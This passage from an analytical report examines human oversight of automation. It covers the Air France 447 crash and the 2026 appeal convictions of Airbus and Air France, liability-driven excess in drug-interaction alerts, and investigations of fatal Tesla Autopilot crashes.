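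At 2:10:51, a synthetic voice began repeating "Stall", and the warning lasted 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it. The copilot at the controls set maximum thrust and kept raising the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, then began to fall.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected. Seconds later the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute and its wings were at more than 40 degrees to the oncoming air. It stopped because the computers need measurements of that angle to trigger the warning, and they reject those measurements when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots. When the copilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the measurements became valid and the warning started again, as if he had caused it. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which was the wrong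 action but seemed to work because the warning stopped.

This may have confused the captain, but it came too late to explain why the aircraft stalled, and the BEA thought recovery was probably already impossible. Everyone on board died when the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

### Separating design, training and crew

Several features of the interface made the problem harder to recognise. The computers had detected that the airspeed measurements disagreed, but they showed the crew no message about it. The fault screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law. It also gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, and the stall warning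 had no specific visual display to confirm it.

The flight director may have done more damage. It shows crossbars on the main display that guide the pilot in pointing the aircraft. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings failed, then came back by themselves several times, and around the time of the stall warning they indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. The BEA suggested that their return made them more believable, because a pilot would assume that the system displayed them only when they were valid.

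Elish puts more weight on the sidesticks, the small control sticks beside each pilot. They give a pilot no physical indication of what the other pilot is doing. The recorders show the second copilot taking control and the first taking it back, neither announcing it properly, and later both moving their sticks at once. By then the aircraft had already stalled. The BEA did not include the sidesticks among the causes.

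The copilots' training had not prepared them for these conditions. Both had practised losing reliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but without the stream of fault messages they met over the Atlantic. They had never practised the procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude. Their stall exercises took place at about 10,000 feet, and they knew the warning was coming. This illustrates Bainbridge's point that operators take over in the situations they have practised least.

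The crew also made mistakes that neither the display nor the training fully explains. The copilot at the controls made large nose-up movements when the aircraft needed almost none. Both copilots noticed that the readings were wrong, but neither called for the airspeed procedure. They told each other little about what they were trying to do. The captain had left without formally naming the less experienced copilot as his relief or responding to that copilot's worries about the weather ahead.

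The BEA studied other cases in which this family of aircraft lost airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews did not carry out the emergency manoeuvre either, and they often doubted the stall warning, but their aircraft stayed close to their flight paths and landed safely. The crew of Flight 447 was therefore not alone in its confusion, which points towards design and training. Flight 447 differed in its long climb, which began with the pilot's own control movements, although the flight director may have encouraged him to continue it.

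Airbus and the authorities had classed a total loss of airspeed readings as "major", a lower category than "hazardous", assuming that pilots would keep control, recognise the failure and follow the procedure. The BEA concluded that these assumptions did not hold in the accident. It also found that regulators had no defined method for checking whether a training programme was good enough to ensure that pilots would respond this way. Certification therefore relied on pilots to respond correctly without adequate evidence that they would, whereas Elish's description of a closed system might suggest that it left them out.

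The BEA states that its investigations do not apportion blame. However, it summarised the accident as a sequence of six events, five of which were things the crew did or failed to do, and listed the reasons for them separately. American news reports drew mostly on the sequence. In the CNN story that Elish quotes, Airbus's prior knowledge of the icing problem appears only in the second half.

### The companies on trial

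French prosecutors pursued Airbus and Air France for involuntary manslaughter, a crime for which companies can be convicted. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but a 2021 order sent it to trial, and the companies were acquitted on 17 April 2023 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). The trial court found that they had committed acts of "imprudence" but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but they appealed ten days after the acquittal.

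The appeal court heard the case from September to November 2025 and convicted both companies on 21 May 2026. The table below lists the six faults the court upheld, taken from its summary, *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

| Company | Fault | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Did not have the fault screen explain the origin of the failure within seconds | Interface, though the court classed it as a failure to inform |
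| Airbus | Did not introduce a stall recovery procedure before the accident | Procedures and training |
| Airbus | Kept the loss of airspeed in the "major" category | Assessment of the sensor failure |
| Airbus | Was slow to tell airlines about the danger of probe icing | Information |
| Air France | Did not train crews suitably for the situation | Training |
| Air France | Made poor use of its own crews' reports of icing in 2008 and 2009 | Information |

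The judgment therefore mainly concerned information, training and how seriously the companies took the sensor failures. Only the fault about the screen directly involves the interface. The judges criticised Airbus for not adding a general message after the first incidents involving all three probes, but they treated even this omission as part of its failure to inform airlines and pilots. They did not hold that the original screen was defective, and their list of faults does not include the sidesticks, the flight director or the way the stall warning stopped and returned.

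The companies were also at fault over the sensors, more for how they responded to known problems than for their choice of probes. An Associated Press investigation found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002 (Newsday, 2026). The probes did exceed certification requirements, and Europe's aviation regulator had decided not to require their replacement. Air France first fitted an aircraft with new probes on 30 May 2009, the day before Flight 447 took off with the old ones.

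The part of the judgment most relevant to human oversight concerns the "major" rating. The court found that a "hazardous" rating would have allowed the aircraft to be grounded, and that the lower rating had kept the regulator from ordering changes to procedures and training. The "major" rating rested on an untested belief that pilots would cope with the failure, and that belief helped delay measures that would have better prepared them to do so.

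Airbus and Air France had blamed the pilots throughout. The judges rejected the argument that the pilots' mistakes broke the chain of causation, and held that each of the companies' faults had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, as saying the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". Her criticism of the lower court's reasoning about criminal guilt resembles Elish's criticism of the news coverage.

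The appeal court also called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", which is harder to reconcile with the investigators' findings about the crew. The pilots were dead and not on trial, and the judges were deciding whether the companies were guilty, not dividing responsibility by percentage as an American jury would under comparative fault. The French pilots' union, SNPL, a civil party in the case, welcomed the result and said in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) that the crash could not be reduced to an isolated human error.

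The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, less than €1,000 for each person who died, and ordered them to pay the costs of the proceedings. Air France paid families €17,500 per victim in 2009, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). For all 228 people, that would total nearly €4 million, about 18 times each company's fine. A fine this small gives an aircraft manufacturer almost no financial reason to redesign a cockpit, though a manslaughter conviction may do more harm to its reputation.

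Both companies announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus objects that the ruling contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' earlier submissions, and asks for a review of the legal questions. Air France pointed out that its criminal liability had "previously been ruled out twice", according to Claims Journal. No decision on the appeals was known by early December 2026, so the convictions could still be overturned.

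## Why does fear of lawsuits lead to too many warnings?

The French appeal court faulted Airbus for not showing a message on its cockpit screen. Companies that sell prescribing software fear a similar finding, and many have responded by alerting doctors to almost any drug interaction that might cause harm. Researchers have named the vendors' fear of lawsuits as a cause of this design.

### How the alerts work

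When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks it against each of the patient's other drugs in a database that rates known interactions by severity. If the rating is high enough, an alert appears on the screen. The doctor must then change the order or override the alert, sometimes by picking a reason from a menu. The software records what it displayed and what the doctor did.

A specialist company usually compiles the drug database, another company builds the records system that displays the alerts, and a hospital buys and configures both. For *Multiple perspectives on clinical decision support* (2015), Ash, Sittig and colleagues visited or interviewed 15 such organisations, including the database company First Data Bank. Every hospital they had studied bought its drug database. Hospitals and vendors agreed about much of the work but differed on legal issues.

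The American government also encouraged these alerts. A 2009 law paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records, and rules issued in 2010 required them to use interaction checks. Some commenters on the draft rules asked the government to limit the checks to the most critical drugs. Officials acknowledged the problem of excessive alerts but replied that judging individual alerts was beyond the scope of the programme.

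### Why vendors keep so many warnings

*Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (Ridgely and Greenberg, 2012), a legal analysis by two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, reports that vendors' lawyers have advised them that a drug interaction missing from the list could become the focus of a lawsuit. If a harmful pair is missing, an injured patient can argue that the vendor failed to warn, but if the pair is listed among thousands of trivial ones, the vendor can show that the doctor received a warning. Ridgely and Greenberg conclude that this fear has led vendors to produce "massively over-inclusive" alerts.

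This is more direct evidence of motive than Elish had for autopilots, but it is second-hand. Ridgely and Greenberg rely on a 2006 article by Kuperman and colleagues and do not quote a lawyer's letter or a company document.

Vendors have also discouraged hospitals from trimming the lists. Some contracts barred hospitals from changing severity levels, and the software often gave them few tools for doing so. Contracts also made hospitals bear the legal risk of any changes. Other common clauses disclaim warranties, limit damages or "hold harmless" the vendor, even when hospital staff have followed its instructions exactly. *Addressing Liability and Clinical Decision Support* (Daniel, 2012), a federal health-technology official's reply to Ridgely and Greenberg, suggests that such terms give vendors less reason to fix the alerts, because they relieve vendors of liability for their own poor design.

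These contracts complicate the liability explanation. A vendor whose losses are covered by hospitals has less to fear from a missing warning, so it should have less reason to warn too much. Some fear may remain because patients have not signed the contract and can still sue the vendor, which must then recover the money from the hospital. The ban on changing severity levels is harder to explain. Ridgely and Greenberg cite a legal commentary suggesting that a vendor might escape or reduce its liability if a hospital's technicians had made even trivial changes to the software. Letting hospitals trim the list of warnings could therefore protect the vendor better than forbidding them to do so.

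Too many warnings might also create liability. A patient's lawyer could argue that so many alerts are useless for safety and are therefore a design defect. Ridgely and Greenberg acknowledge that "it is not at all clear where the greater risk for vendors actually lies". Vendors may find it easier to imagine a lawsuit over a missing warning than a lawsuit over too many.

Long lists have other causes too. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* describes nine barriers to a shorter list, and fear of lawsuits is not among them. Drug databases overlap little in the interactions they treat as important, and local experts also disagree. Reviewing the evidence is expensive, and someone must repeat the work as knowledge changes. Database companies also have trouble using a patient's age or laboratory results to filter out irrelevant alerts, because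 that information is in another company's records system.

### How often doctors override the alerts

Alert fatigue means paying less attention to warnings after seeing many unhelpful ones. Researchers usually look for it in the override rate, the share of alerts that doctors dismiss without changing the order. An early review put this rate at 49 to 96 percent for drug interaction alerts, according to *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (2015). Ridgely and Greenberg cite a 2007 review that included individual studies with rates of 88 and 89 percent.

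Later studies mostly found similar rates. Bryant and colleagues found that doctors at two university hospitals overrode 93 percent of 2,455 interaction and allergy alerts, as *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (2018) reports. A 2020 review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, gives a range of 56 to 96 percent for interaction alerts. At a Saudi hospital in 2020, doctors overrode 92 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023). Even among alerts labelled "very severe", doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88 percent of 38,409 between 2019 and 2021, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022).

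Staff overrode 98 percent of 850,672 alerts in Canadian records for 2023, the highest recent override rate, according to *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026). That count covers all medication alerts, and pharmacists saw more of them than any other group, so it does not show that doctors now heed interaction alerts less often.

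Override rates also depend on how researchers count overrides. Some count only the button a doctor clicks in the alert box, while others check whether the doctor changed the prescription afterwards. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) found three studies that used both methods. Checking prescriptions raised the measured acceptance rate from 18 to 47 percent in one study, from 26 to 41 percent in another and from 40 to 66 percent in the third. This method can overstate the alert's effect, because the doctor might have made the same change without it.

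In the Saudi hospital, doctors explained 60 percent of overrides by saying they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose "as recommended". The study counted these responses as overrides, even though the doctors said they were taking the advice. They may not always have done what they said they would. Hussain and colleagues cite a study that found evidence of monitoring in only 36 percent of cases where the prescriber had promised it.

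Overriding most alerts can be the right response when the alerts are poor. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* (2022) found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. A perfectly attentive doctor would override the other ten, or 91 percent of the alerts.

Researchers have to judge overrides individually to find oversight failures. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and judged 32 percent of the overrides inappropriate. Some of these involved drug combinations that put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. At the teaching hospital with the "very severe" alerts, pharmacists recommended a change after 3.2 percent of the overrides they reviewed. The first study deliberately sampled heavy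 overriders, which may explain part of the difference.

Ancker and colleagues found that prescribers paid less attention to each alert when they received more alerts per patient visit, according to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025).

### The prescriber's bind

If a doctor dismisses an alert and harms a patient, the patient's lawyer can use the record of that dismissal against the doctor. Ridgely and Greenberg found two Louisiana cases in which courts faulted doctors for not considering warnings in the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a drug guide. They reason that a court would be even less forgiving if the warning had appeared on screen while the doctor was prescribing the drug.

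Ridgely and Greenberg expect courts to also hold doctors liable for following bad advice from the software, since doctors are supposed to use their own judgement. American law treats pilots who rely on an autopilot in much the same way. A doctor could turn the alerts off where the software allows it, but the software would record that too.

Ridgely and Greenberg call this a "Catch-22" because doctors cannot attend to every alert, yet the system collects evidence that they saw and ignored each one. Doctors are close to being a moral crumple zone, since they have full authority over each order but little control over how many warnings come with it.

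The same records could help the doctor. If they show that the warning he dismissed before a patient died looked just like hundreds of false ones, a jury might more easily forgive the mistake. Hoffman and Podgurski (2012), in *Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, discuss how data on alert accuracy could serve as evidence in malpractice cases.

### When is a warning worth showing?

Suppose an order has a probability *p* of causing harm, a warning would prevent a loss of *L*, and interrupting the doctor costs *c*. The warning is worth showing when

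*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *L*.

For example, if the loss is $20,000 and the interruption costs $2, the software should warn whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 10,000.

A vendor does not bear all of either cost. If it expects to pay a share *a* of the loss and a share *b* of the cost of interruption, it will prefer to warn when

*p* > (*b* / *a*) × (*c* / *L*).

The vendor's threshold is too low whenever *b*, its share of the interruption cost, is smaller than *a*, its share of the loss. If it expects to pay 5 percent of the loss but only 0.1 percent of the interruption cost, it will warn about risks as small as 1 in 500,000, a threshold 50 times too low. The vendor bears little of the interruption cost because doctors lose the time, but it bears some because annoyed hospitals may buy another product.

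These formulas assume that doctors always heed the warning. If they heed it only a fraction *h* of the time, its benefit falls to *h* × *p* × *L*, and the proper threshold rises to *c* / (*h* × *L*). At a heeding rate of 12 percent, the software should warn only about risks above roughly 1 in 1,200. So a designer concerned with patients should show fewer warnings as doctors heed fewer of them, but a vendor concerned with lawsuits has no such reason to cut back, because displaying a warning helps its defence whether or not anyone heeds it.

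An extra alert also makes doctors less likely to heed the others. The illustration below compares a broad list with a narrow one over 10,000 orders, 20 of which contain a dangerous interaction. The broad list's rates match those Ridgely and Greenberg cite from the 2007 review, in which 11 percent of orders triggered alerts and doctors went ahead despite 88 percent of them. The other inputs are invented.

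| | Broad list | Narrow list |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 1,100 | 60 |
| Dangerous interactions covered | 20 | 16 |
| Share of alerts heeded | 12% | 60% |
| Dangerous orders stopped | 20 × 0.12 = 2.4 | 16 × 0.60 = 9.6 |
| Dangerous orders that go through after an alert | 17.6 | 6.4 |
| Dangerous orders that go through without an alert | 0 | 4 |

The narrow list stops four times as many dangerous orders as the broad one. The broad list covers four more interactions, but doctors heed 12 percent of its warnings, so the additions stop only 0.48 more orders. The share of warnings they heed for the original 16 interactions also falls by 48 percentage points, which lets through 7.68 orders they would have stopped with the narrow list.

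The last row shows why a vendor might still choose the broad list. The narrow list leaves four dangerous orders without a warning, and each could lead to a claim that the vendor should have given one. The broad list warns about every dangerous order, so although the total number that go through rises from 10.4 to 17.6, the software has a record of warning the doctor each time.

The result does not depend much on the 60 percent figure. If doctors heeded only 15 percent of the narrow list's alerts, it would stop 2.4 dangerous orders (16 × 0.15), the same number as the broad list, so it does better at any higher rate. Slight and colleagues studied practices that had already screened out many unimportant alerts, and doctors there accepted 40 percent of the alerts. At that rate the narrow list would stop 6.4 dangerous orders.

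A more important assumption is that doctors are no more likely to heed a dangerous alert than a harmless one. If they can pick out the dangerous alerts at a glance, the broad list may be better. They heed 132 of its 1,100 alerts, which is enough to include all 20 dangerous ones. The broad list would stop more dangerous cases than the narrow list's 9.6 once doctors heeded more than 48 percent of its dangerous alerts. If they recognized every dangerous alert, the broad list would stop 20 cases and the narrow list 16.

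Doctors do not seem very good at telling serious alerts from minor ones. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a study in which the most serious alerts won acceptance only a little more often than the less serious ones did. This is only rough evidence, because the severity label describes a pair of drugs in general and may not match the danger to a particular patient.

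*Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing* (2026) treats alerts as a signal detection problem, in which catching more dangers usually means raising more false alarms. It concludes from earlier hospital research that the alert threshold may deserve as much attention as the contents of the database.

### Would shorter lists bring more lawsuits?

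Kesselheim and colleagues, in a 2011 article that Ridgely and Greenberg cite, examined product liability principles and research on the alerts and found that vendors could tailor their warnings more finely without a high risk of litigation for themselves, hospitals or doctors. They recommended stronger government regulation and international guidelines on the most important warnings to reduce the risk further.

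Ridgely and Greenberg searched for lawsuits and found very few. In one national database of verdicts and settlements, their search for drug interactions returned 22 results, of which perhaps six to eight were malpractice claims against doctors over an interaction. A search for "medical malpractice" returned more than 10,000. They also searched appeal decisions, which set precedents for later cases, and found none in which a drug-interaction alert determined the outcome. They reported that no court had yet applied product liability standards to computer software.

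The scarcity of cases suggests that vendors' fears were exaggerated, but Ridgely and Greenberg did not know how complete the databases were. Vendors were also already warning about almost everything, so few patients could have sued over a missing warning. Such lawsuits might become more common if the lists of warnings were shorter.

Vendors may also remain fearful because no court has ruled that a carefully chosen list of warnings is acceptable. Well-known cases may influence people more than their number justifies. In the mid-1980s, Libby Zion died in a New York hospital after an alleged drug interaction. A jury found her doctors negligent, and the controversy led to limits on trainee doctors' working hours, although the verdict set no legal precedent.

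### Proposals for a shared list

An earlier commentary, *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk* (Greenberg and Ridgely, 2011), described the situation as a "perverse equilibrium" in which the law makes patients, doctors and hospitals all worse off. The main remedy it proposed was a list of clinically significant interactions agreed by experts. A vendor that used the list could defend leaving out a warning by citing the profession's judgement instead of its own.

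Their 2012 article considers five ways to give such a list legal weight:

- Medical and pharmacy societies could endorse it, which would help make it part of the standard of care that courts apply to doctors.
- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could review the software as a high-risk medical device. Under a 2008 Supreme Court decision, full approval would block most state product liability claims.
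- The government could include the list in the rules for its electronic-records payments.
- The federal office that certifies records systems could make the list part of its standard.
- Congress could create a safe harbour, a rule protecting people who use the approved list.

Under this narrow safe harbour, a patient could still sue over careless prescribing but could not use the doctor's choice of the shorter list as evidence of negligence. Congress could also protect vendors by declaring that software is not defective merely because it lets users limit the alerts. Ridgely and Greenberg doubted that Congress had a good enough reason to override state law, since they had found no compelling evidence that a shorter list would increase doctors' legal risk. They preferred a combination of expert agreement, government endorsement and suitable contracts.

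Daniel agreed that a list could help but thought it would be hard and expensive to maintain, especially as doctors learn more about how genes affect patients' responses to drugs. She also thought FDA regulation was unlikely soon, because the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, had recommended against it for the time being. She favoured designs that guide doctors without interrupting them, such as placing the safest option first in a menu.

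Hoffman and Podgurski objected to a fixed list of drug combinations that doctors should always avoid, because many combinations are acceptable for some patients. They wanted each alert to explain the risk, the evidence for it, what might reduce it and what the doctor could do. This fits the Saudi data, in which doctors often planned to keep both drugs and monitor the patient. But better explanations help only if doctors read them, and doctors will not read 1,100 of them. Hoffman and Podgurski also proposed a process for choosing which interactions should trigger alerts, so they too accepted that some should not.

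### What redesigned alerts achieved

Tiered alerts look or behave differently according to severity. The software may interrupt the doctor for a dangerous drug interaction but show only a note for a minor one. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, compared hospital alerts with and without tiers. Doctors accepted 100 percent of the most severe alerts with tiers and 34 percent without them, according to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*.

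The rate of exactly 100 percent may not show that doctors paid attention to top-tier alerts, because the software would produce the same figure if it did not let doctors override them. The study also compared different hospitals, whose doctors may have differed in other ways. Alerts that doctors cannot override can be dangerous, and Hussain and colleagues cite cases in which such alerts prevented patients from receiving potentially life-saving treatment in time.

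Hussain and colleagues reviewed 39 articles and found that neither tiering alerts nor making doctors give a reason for an override appeared to increase acceptance. Requiring a reason adds to the record but also to doctors' work. The only change that seemed to help was sending some alerts to pharmacists, who could ignore the irrelevant ones and contact the doctor about the rest. In the studies that checked what happened to the prescription, doctors accepted 39 percent of the advice from pop-up boxes and 62 percent of the advice that reached them in other ways. Many of the pharmacists' alerts concerned antibiotics or doses for patients with kidney disease, so this approach might work less well for drug interactions.

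Hospitals have gained more control over the lists. Since 2010, federal certification has required records systems to let certain users adjust interaction alerts. The rule covered only what the software could do, so a contract could still leave the hospital with the legal risk of adjusting them.

Expert reviews of several databases reduced the number of drug interactions in the highest severity category by 60 to 70 percent, according to Pharmacy Times' *customization of drug interaction software*. The article warns that cruder methods can remove important alerts and leave unhelpful ones in place. Fierce Healthcare's *Study* reports that other researchers examined 4,077 drug pairs, which had caused 158,794 alerts in six months, to find low-priority interactions that need not interrupt the doctor.

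Even the most severe category of alerts can include too many. At the teaching hospital with the "very severe" alerts, one combination of two types of blood thinner caused half of them. The software checked too long a period for overlapping prescriptions and ignored relevant facts about the patient, such as heart test results. Fixing those faults would require better software as well as a shorter list.

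## What have investigators found in crashes where a driver was supposed to supervise the car?

Like prescribing software, a car with driver assistance records many of its warnings and what the driver did next. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) have used these records to reconstruct crashes. The NTSB investigates individual accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. NHTSA regulates vehicle safety and can require recalls.

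### Three fatal crashes with Autopilot

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 miles per hour near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. The Tesla's driver did not brake or steer. The car did not react either, because Tesla had not designed its systems to recognise crossing traffic.

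Autopilot, which combines Autosteer with adaptive cruise control, had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. The weight of the driver's hands was enough to trigger its steering-wheel sensor, which detected them for a total of 25 seconds, about 1 percent of the time Autopilot was on.

During the trip, the dashboard displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times, and a chime followed six times. The car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, and a second, louder chime never sounded. He seems to have touched the wheel whenever a warning appeared, then let go. At highway speed, the first warning could take one to five minutes to appear, and at 74 miles per hour the car would travel about six miles in five minutes.

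The owner's manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on roads with entry and exit ramps, but the road near Williston had ordinary junctions. The car used map data on road types to limit its speed on some roads, but it classed this highway as a "preferred roadway" and would have let the driver set a speed of up to 90 miles per hour. The manual's ten pages on driver assistance contained 16 warnings and four cautions, but the software did not enforce the restriction on where to use Autosteer.

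Four months after the crash, Tesla shortened the delay before the first warning to two minutes on a clear highway and three minutes behind another car. Drivers who received three warnings lost Autosteer for an hour or until they restarted the car. The NTSB noted that drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. It recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to suitable conditions and find better ways to detect inattention.

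On 23 March 2018 in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered Walter Huang's Tesla Model X out of its lane and into the paved area between the highway and an exit, where it hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 miles per hour. Huang had told relatives that Autopilot had made the same error there several times before, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him.

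*Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article by researchers in human-automation interaction, quotes Tesla as saying that the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention "despite the car providing multiple warnings to do so". According to the NTSB's 2018 preliminary report, those warnings were two visual alerts and one audible alert about his hands, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. In the last minute, the car detected his hands on the wheel for 34 seconds, but not in the final six. In a statement after the crash, quoted in The Truth About Cars' *NTSB* (2020), Tesla said he had an unobstructed view of the barrier for about five seconds.

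Jeremy Banner's crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019 closely resembled the one in Williston. A truck pulled out of a farm's access road without fully stopping and crossed at about 11 miles per hour in front of his Model 3. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, Banner took no evasive action.

Overdrive's *Tesla sedan's Autopilot system was active at time of fatal crash* reports that Banner had switched on Autopilot only about ten seconds before impact. The message telling him to be prepared to take over would have appeared moments before he needed to. The car stopped detecting his hands less than eight seconds before impact, far too short a gap to trigger a hands-off warning under the 2016 timings. Ten seconds is also too short for the vigilance decrement that Mackworth measured to set in. Banner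 may have trusted Autopilot from earlier trips, or switched it on so that he could attend to something else.

The NTSB found that both the driver and the design played a part in all three crashes.

| Crash | Driver | Design of the car | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Inattention due to overreliance on automation | Allowed long periods of inattention and use contrary to Tesla's warnings | Truck driver failed to yield |
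| Mountain View, 2018 | Distraction, probably by a phone game, and overreliance | Autopilot steered out of the lane, and the car monitored the driver ineffectively | California agencies' failures over the damaged barrier made the injuries worse |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Inattention due to overreliance on automation | Allowed inattention, and Tesla did not limit Autopilot to suitable conditions | Truck driver failed to yield, and NHTSA had no method of checking makers' safeguards |

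The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The family of a driver who dies therefore cannot show a jury the NTSB's conclusion that the design contributed to the crash, and has to prove it again with its own experts.

### The regulator's investigation and the 2023 recall

NHTSA also investigated the Williston crash, but in January 2017 it closed the case without finding a defect. It opened a new investigation in August 2021 after several Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles stopped on the road. One of these crashes happened in Culver City, California, in 2018. According to Consumer Reports, the driver had not touched the wheel for 3 minutes and 41 seconds.

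By the time it closed the case in April 2024, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. The NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), its closing summary, explains that 489 of them lacked enough data, were another vehicle's fault, did not involve Autopilot or were otherwise unrelated to the investigation. The other 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.
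- In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road.
- In 111, the driver had turned off Autosteer by moving the wheel, apparently without meaning to, and the car left the road.

Investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of the frontal crashes. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for at least ten seconds in 19, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Investigators could also establish how drivers responded in 135 crashes. In 82 percent of these, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

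These drivers had mostly done what the car required. NHTSA found that they crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". In an earlier group of 11 crashes with emergency and road maintenance vehicles, the car had detected every driver's hands on the wheel before impact, but none of the drivers took evasive action two to five seconds before it. Nine of the 11 had received no attention alert until the final minute, and four had received none since last switching on Autopilot, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022).

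NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". Autopilot could do a great deal and was easy to switch on, but it did little to ensure drivers were watching. It also resisted drivers' attempts to adjust the steering, and Autosteer switched off if they persisted. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer, then resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

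This design also helps explain the 111 accidental disengagements. Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied most closely, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer. Some drivers may have thought they were helping the car steer when they had taken over the steering completely.

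The investigation cannot show whether Autopilot causes more crashes than ordinary driving. NHTSA examined only crashes, so it did not count the drivers who intervened in time. Tesla also does not learn of every crash, because its cars mostly report those severe enough to set off an airbag or similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to American police. NHTSA therefore based its finding on how the crashes happened rather than on a simple comparison of crash rates.

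In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. Tesla accepted in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". A software update made warnings more prominent and added checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose access to the feature, according to Teslarati. The NTSB had recommended that Tesla prevent drivers from using Autosteer on unsuitable roads, but the update still allowed it.

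By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But on the day it closed the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. Quartz reports that the agency cited crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests. NHTSA also noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. No outcome of this inquiry was known by early December 2026.

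In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later, it opened a second investigation, covering 2.88 million cars, after 58 reports of the software breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights or changing into oncoming lanes. Those reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Xinhua story republished by Sina Auto.

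In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the visibility investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million cars and also examines whether the system warns drivers effectively, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates*. Federal records released by November 2026 listed three more fatal crashes with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving engaged. Hill and Parkinson (2026) note in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions limit what the public can learn from the records.

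### Does Autopilot switch off to avoid liability?

NHTSA reported in 2022 that, on average across 16 crashes with emergency and road maintenance vehicles, Autopilot "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact." Drawing on this finding, some critics claim that Tesla programs Autopilot to switch off just before a crash so that the company can say it was not in use. The agency did not say why Autopilot gave up control, and it made no finding about Tesla's intent.

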